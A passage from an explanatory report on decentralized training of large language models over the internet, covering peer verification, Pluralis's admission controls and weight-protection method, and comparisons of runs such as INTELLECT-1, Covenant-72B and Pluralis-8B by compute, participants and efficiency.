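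Verde is not ready to check the work on a network like Hivemind's. RepOps guarantees matching results only when each peer uses a single GPU and 32-bit numbers, so it does not cover runs in which many peers average their gradients. If all the peers collude on the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for Verde to resolve. Arun and colleagues also left open how to pay peers for the duplicate work and how to run the referee on a blockchain such as Ethereum, which has no built-in support for this kind of arithmetic.

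Verde also accepts only the exact calculation the client specified. Lidin and colleagues point out that such a system cannot reward a miner for finding a better way to train.

### Pluralis's control over who joins

Pluralis does most of its checking before a peer joins. In Agora, a central service called the Authorizer controls which peers can join. Avraham and colleagues explain that the Authorizer can test whether a computer has enough computing power and a good enough connection, whether other peers can reach it, and whether its owner has logged in to an account. It also checks that the computer is running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software.

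The Authorizer then gives the peer a signed credential containing the peer's identity, public key and an expiry date. When two peers connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential. Each must also sign a message with its private key, so a stolen credential is useless without that key. The peers can do this without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, and Pluralis can expel a peer by refusing to renew its credential.

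This keeps out unauthorised computers, but it does not prove that an admitted peer is doing honest work. Snewin calls the software check in Node0, Agora's predecessor, "a weak form of verification" and says Pluralis should eventually add checks on the work within each stage and training methods that tolerate dishonest peers. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Agora's operator still has no direct way to confirm that a peer is doing its job.

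Outsiders do not calculate averages in Agora, so they cannot return false ones. But an outsider who got past the software check could still submit bad weights. Each peer's influence on the average depends on how many examples it has processed, and peers count these themselves, so a dishonest peer could presumably exaggerate its count.

Templar and Pluralis both call their runs permissionless. Anyone could register as a miner with Templar and start submitting updates, but peers could join Pluralis's run only if Pluralis admitted them, and Pluralis could later remove them.

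### A model that nobody can take away

Pluralis proposes to give those who supply computing a share of what people pay to use the finished model over the network. This plan fails if a participant can download the whole model and run it privately. Each peer holds only one stage of the model, but an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by repeatedly changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not fit together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply it by 15. The peers pick a random number, such as 2. The first weight becomes 3 × 2 = 6 and the second becomes 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the two stages still multiply the input by 15. Later the peers repeat this with 4,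 and the weights become 24 and 0.625. An attacker who combines the old 6 with the new 0.625 gets 3.75 instead of 15.

The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and peers delete each matrix after applying it. Someone who sees two consecutive versions could still convert one to the other, so newcomers have to wait for at least two changes. With a change every 30 seconds, running the model took about 3% longer and needed 10% more GPU memory.

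How well this works depends heavily on how many computers the attacker controls. The researchers assume that the network reassigns computers at random after every change. According to their formulas, if a model has ten stages and ten copies of each, an attacker with 0.1% of the computers would almost certainly collect every stage within 1,000 changes if the weights stayed compatible. With the protection, that attacker's chance of getting a usable set is less than one in a billion even after a million changes, or nearly a year. But an attacker with 1% of the computers would succeed about three times out of four over the same period. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each computer in the same stage to make such attacks harder.

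An attacker could also collect mismatched stages and retrain them until they worked together. In tests on a model with 1 billion weights, this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. An attacker who sees the same input pass through the network at two different times can calculate the missing matrix instead, but Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. They tested the method only in simulations on single machines.

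Hiding the weights also creates a safety risk. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor what the model does and enforce rules on its use.

The method cannot be used in Agora without changes, because it needs an optimizer that tracks only a running average of the gradients, and Agora's AdamW also tracks their squares. Pluralis operated machines in every stage of Agora's 2026 run, so the company could have assembled the full model.

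There is also no sign that Pluralis has paid contributors. A public dashboard showed their contribution scores and rankings, but Avraham and colleagues mention no payment. Templar's miners, by contrast, received crypto tokens for their work.

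## How large the training runs were and who supplied the computing

Researchers usually compare training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they took, which is roughly 6 × weights × training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and four more to calculate the gradient. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

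| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | Operations, by the formula | Participants | Hivemind code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | up to 14 peers at once | No |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 303 | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | announced March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70 miners, about 17 at once | No |
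| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 outside peers, about 60 at once | Yes |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | not published | Partly |

The largest run, Covenant-72B from the team behind Templar, did not use Hivemind. It took about 18 times as many operations as Pluralis-8B, the largest run built on Hivemind's code. Pluralis describes its 13-billion-weight run as a test of the new architecture, which explains why it processed so little text.

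### INTELLECT-1 and what Prime Intellect did next

Each INTELLECT-1 peer was a server with eight H100 GPUs. Prime Intellect approved participants in advance. Peers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then averaged for about 8, so they spent 82% of their time training.

The model was weak for its size, but that may have had little to do with the distance between the computers that trained it. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing to train.

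Prime Intellect then turned to reinforcement learning. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 peers helped train an existing model with 32 billion weights, mostly by generating attempts at problems. This method suits slow connections because a peer can generate useful attempts with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The next model, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Epoch AI notes that the company trained it "in a centralized setting".

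By October 2026, Prime Intellect was promoting swarms of AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote Prime Intellect's coding agent in two weeks, using the company's sandbox and inference services. The company seems to have shifted its attention from pooling GPUs for training to providing infrastructure for agents.

### Covenant-72B

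*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest collaborative one yet over the internet. The claim looks right. The next largest run trained Consilience, Nous Research's model with 40 billion weights, and took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations.

The run combined Gauntlet with SparseLoCo, a compressed version of DiLoCo. A miner trains alone for 30 steps, then sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its pseudo-gradient. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the miner sends 896 bits per 4,096 entries instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient.

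Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round with 20 miners, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so each miner has to download about 37 gigabytes from the other 19, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. It would take 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so the researchers may have confused megabits with megabytes. If they did, the miners had connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are rare in homes.

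Each miner needed at least eight B200s, which are datacentre GPUs rather than consumer ones, so the roughly 17 miners contributing at any one time had at least 135 between them.

Lidin and colleagues tested the model against two earlier internet-trained models and two that their developers trained in datacentres:

| Model | Trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
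| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) | over the internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65 billion) | in a datacentre | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | in a datacentre | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, so Consilience had learned almost nothing that the exam measures. Covenant-72B is roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which took nearly twice as much computing. However, Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and Covenant-72B benefited from newer training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, called Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

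The team left Bittensor soon afterwards. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, the team's founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting his authority over the subnet to regain control of it. The subnet continued as Teutonic, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the subnet planned to train a model with a trillion weights.

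### Who trained Node0 and Pluralis-8B

Pluralis's runs were smaller but open to people with a single GPU. Node0 lasted just over three weeks, and Snewin counts 303 active participants, though elsewhere he reports over 1,700 GPUs. Only 78 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ operations, which one RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, could perform in about eight hours at full speed. The other 225 together supplied at most 14% of the run's computing.

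Avraham and colleagues report that 330 outside peers, belonging to 176 operators, helped train Pluralis-8B. Only Pluralis's machines took part in the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps. After that, outsiders could join if they had an approved type of GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, as well as at least 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. Peers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

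Many of these machines were probably not home computers. More than half had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming GPUs, but 22% had the L40S, a datacentre GPU, and the median peer had 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has. Pluralis says its runs include home computers, cloud instances and small operators' machines on GPU marketplaces.

Pluralis limited the run to about 60 outside peers at a time. It admitted 208 of the 612 clients that asked to join, counted by IP address, and rejected the rest mainly because the run was full. Letting more in would probably not have sped up training, because the bottleneck was the last stage, which Pluralis ran on 16 of its own machines. It chose not to add more machines there because more copies of a stage are harder to keep in agreement.

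Outsiders supplied an estimated 44% of the run's computing capacity, based on the per-stage figures in Avraham and colleagues' report. Pluralis had 8 machines on the first stage and 16 on the last, averaging 504 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) each on both stages. It also had 4 machines on each of the five middle stages. If those were the same type, they supplied 20 × 504 = 10,080 of the middle stages' 27,658 teraFLOP/s, and outsiders supplied the other 17,578, out of 39,749 for the whole run.

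Outsiders' share of the actual work was probably lower. GPUs in the middle stages achieved about 20% of their theoretical speed, compared with 36 to 39% in the first and last stages. If outsiders' GPUs were as busy as Pluralis's in the same stages, outsiders did about 35% of the computing. Both estimates are for the middle of the run; an early reading of Pluralis's live dashboard showed outsiders supplying only 8% of capacity.

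Pluralis also did all the averaging and ran about 745 trainers at a time. Trainers do not need GPUs, so the capacity figures exclude them.

### Pluralis-8B's computing and results

Avraham and colleagues report 3.08 × 10²² operations, 19% more than the formula gives. They do not explain how they counted, but the likely reason is attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. The formula counts only multiplications by weights. Attention adds about 12 × layers × width × sequence length for each token:

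12 × 32 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 8 × 10⁹ operations

That adds 0.4 × 10²² over 500 billion tokens, for a total of 2.98 × 10²². The small remaining difference from the reported figure may come from how tokens were counted, since Pluralis's website gives 531.8 billion. Agora's peers also repeat each forward pass before the backward pass to save memory. Counting these repeated passes would put the total well above the reported figure, so the researchers presumably left them out.

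The final training loss was 2.41. The researchers also trained the same model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower than the main run's over that period. The small gap is good evidence that dropouts and failed averaging rounds did little harm. When many peers left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps. Both runs used the same compressed architecture and sparse averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those two changes hurt performance relative to ordinary training.

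The run also stopped before the end of its learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the updates shrink. The schedule covered 154,900 steps, or 1.3 trillion tokens. At step 60,000 the learning rate was still above 60% of its peak, and the model might have improved further if Pluralis had lowered the rate before stopping.

### Claims about openness and efficiency

Templar has the stronger claim to permissionless training, since Pluralis decided who could join its runs. But in practice, people needed a datacentre server to join Templar's Covenant-72B run, while Pluralis-8B accepted people with a single gaming GPU.

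Avraham and colleagues also believe that Pluralis-8B was the first run with over a billion weights to use a changing mix of different GPUs, but Pluralis's own Node0 had already done that with 7.5 billion.

The number of participants is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 registrations on Covenant-72B. They gave a minimum because registrations can change hands. One person can also hold several, so the number of separate owners could be lower.

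The efficiency claims are harder to compare because they measure different things:

- **Covenant-72B: 94.5%.** This is the share of each round that miners spent training instead of communicating. It ignores rejected work. On average 24.4 miners submitted updates each round and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them, so only about 65% of the miners' time went into updates that reached the model. Some of the rejected updates may have been copies that took little computing.
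- **Pluralis-8B: 63%.** This compares tokens processed per unit of theoretical GPU capacity with a similar model on H100s in a datacentre. It includes time that GPUs spent waiting, which makes it a stricter measure.
- **Hermes 4.3: equal to a datacentre.** Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says that 24 peers hid all their communication behind computation and so matched the throughput of centralized training.

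These figures don't measure how much a model learns from each token. Epoch AI estimates that going from one peer to eight with DiLoCo reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5 would. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 peers would need about six times as much computing as a centralized one.

### Does communication get easier as models grow?

Avraham and colleagues extend SWARM's square-cube law to Agora, arguing that the ratio of computing to traffic improves with deeper stages as well as wider layers. Suppose a stage has *L* layers and represents each token with *d* numbers, which the peer compresses by a factor of *c* before sending. The computing per token grows as *L* × *d*², while the traffic grows as *d*/*c*, so the ratio is proportional to *L* × *d* × *c*.

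Larger models may also compress better. A test model with 1 billion weights and a width of 2,048 needed 40 shared directions, for 51-fold compression. Pluralis-8B was 2.5 times as wide but needed only about 51 directions, for 100-fold compression. The researchers acknowledge that two models are not enough to establish a trend.

By this reasoning, averaging within a stage stays about as hard as the stage grows. If the number of peers and the batch size stay the same, a stage with twice as many weights has twice as much to average, but each training step also takes about twice as long.

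The argument is sound for bandwidth, but bandwidth was not the main constraint in Pluralis-8B, where connections faster than the 200-megabit minimum did not help. Other overheads do grow. Newcomers take longer to download a larger stage, and splitting the model into more stages instead adds trips across the network, each with its own delay. More peers need more coordination. Once outsiders joined Pluralis-8B, DHT operations on Pluralis's machines took 9 to 10 times as long. Averaging also has to stay reliable. In tests on the smaller model, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of peers completed an averaging round.

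Above all, somebody still has to supply the computing. At Pluralis-8B's pace, a run the size of Covenant-72B would take about two years.

### Distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about one-thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

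Epoch AI did not expect decentralized training networks to catch up with frontier training this decade. It considered bandwidth a solvable problem and assembling enough hardware a harder one. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the total used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025. From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that rapid growth might last another three to six years.

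The evidence since then is less encouraging. Epoch AI's list of the largest completed runs included Consilience, at about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. A year later, the largest known run is Covenant-72B, which is less than twice as big and was already under way when the list was made. If frontier training grew 5-fold over that year, as it had before, the gap between frontier and decentralized runs has widened to roughly 3,000-fold.

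Templar's network may also have been smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 that of a frontier datacentre. But the batch sizes and round times in Lidin and colleagues' report imply an average of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ for Covenant-72B, less than 1/4,000 of the datacentre's speed.

Even among openly developed models, the largest training runs now use centrally supplied hardware. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the Marin project is training a model on 18 trillion tokens with GPU time donated by a single foundation. The project therefore did not have to recruit, pay or check strangers to get that computing. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times as many as for Covenant-72B.
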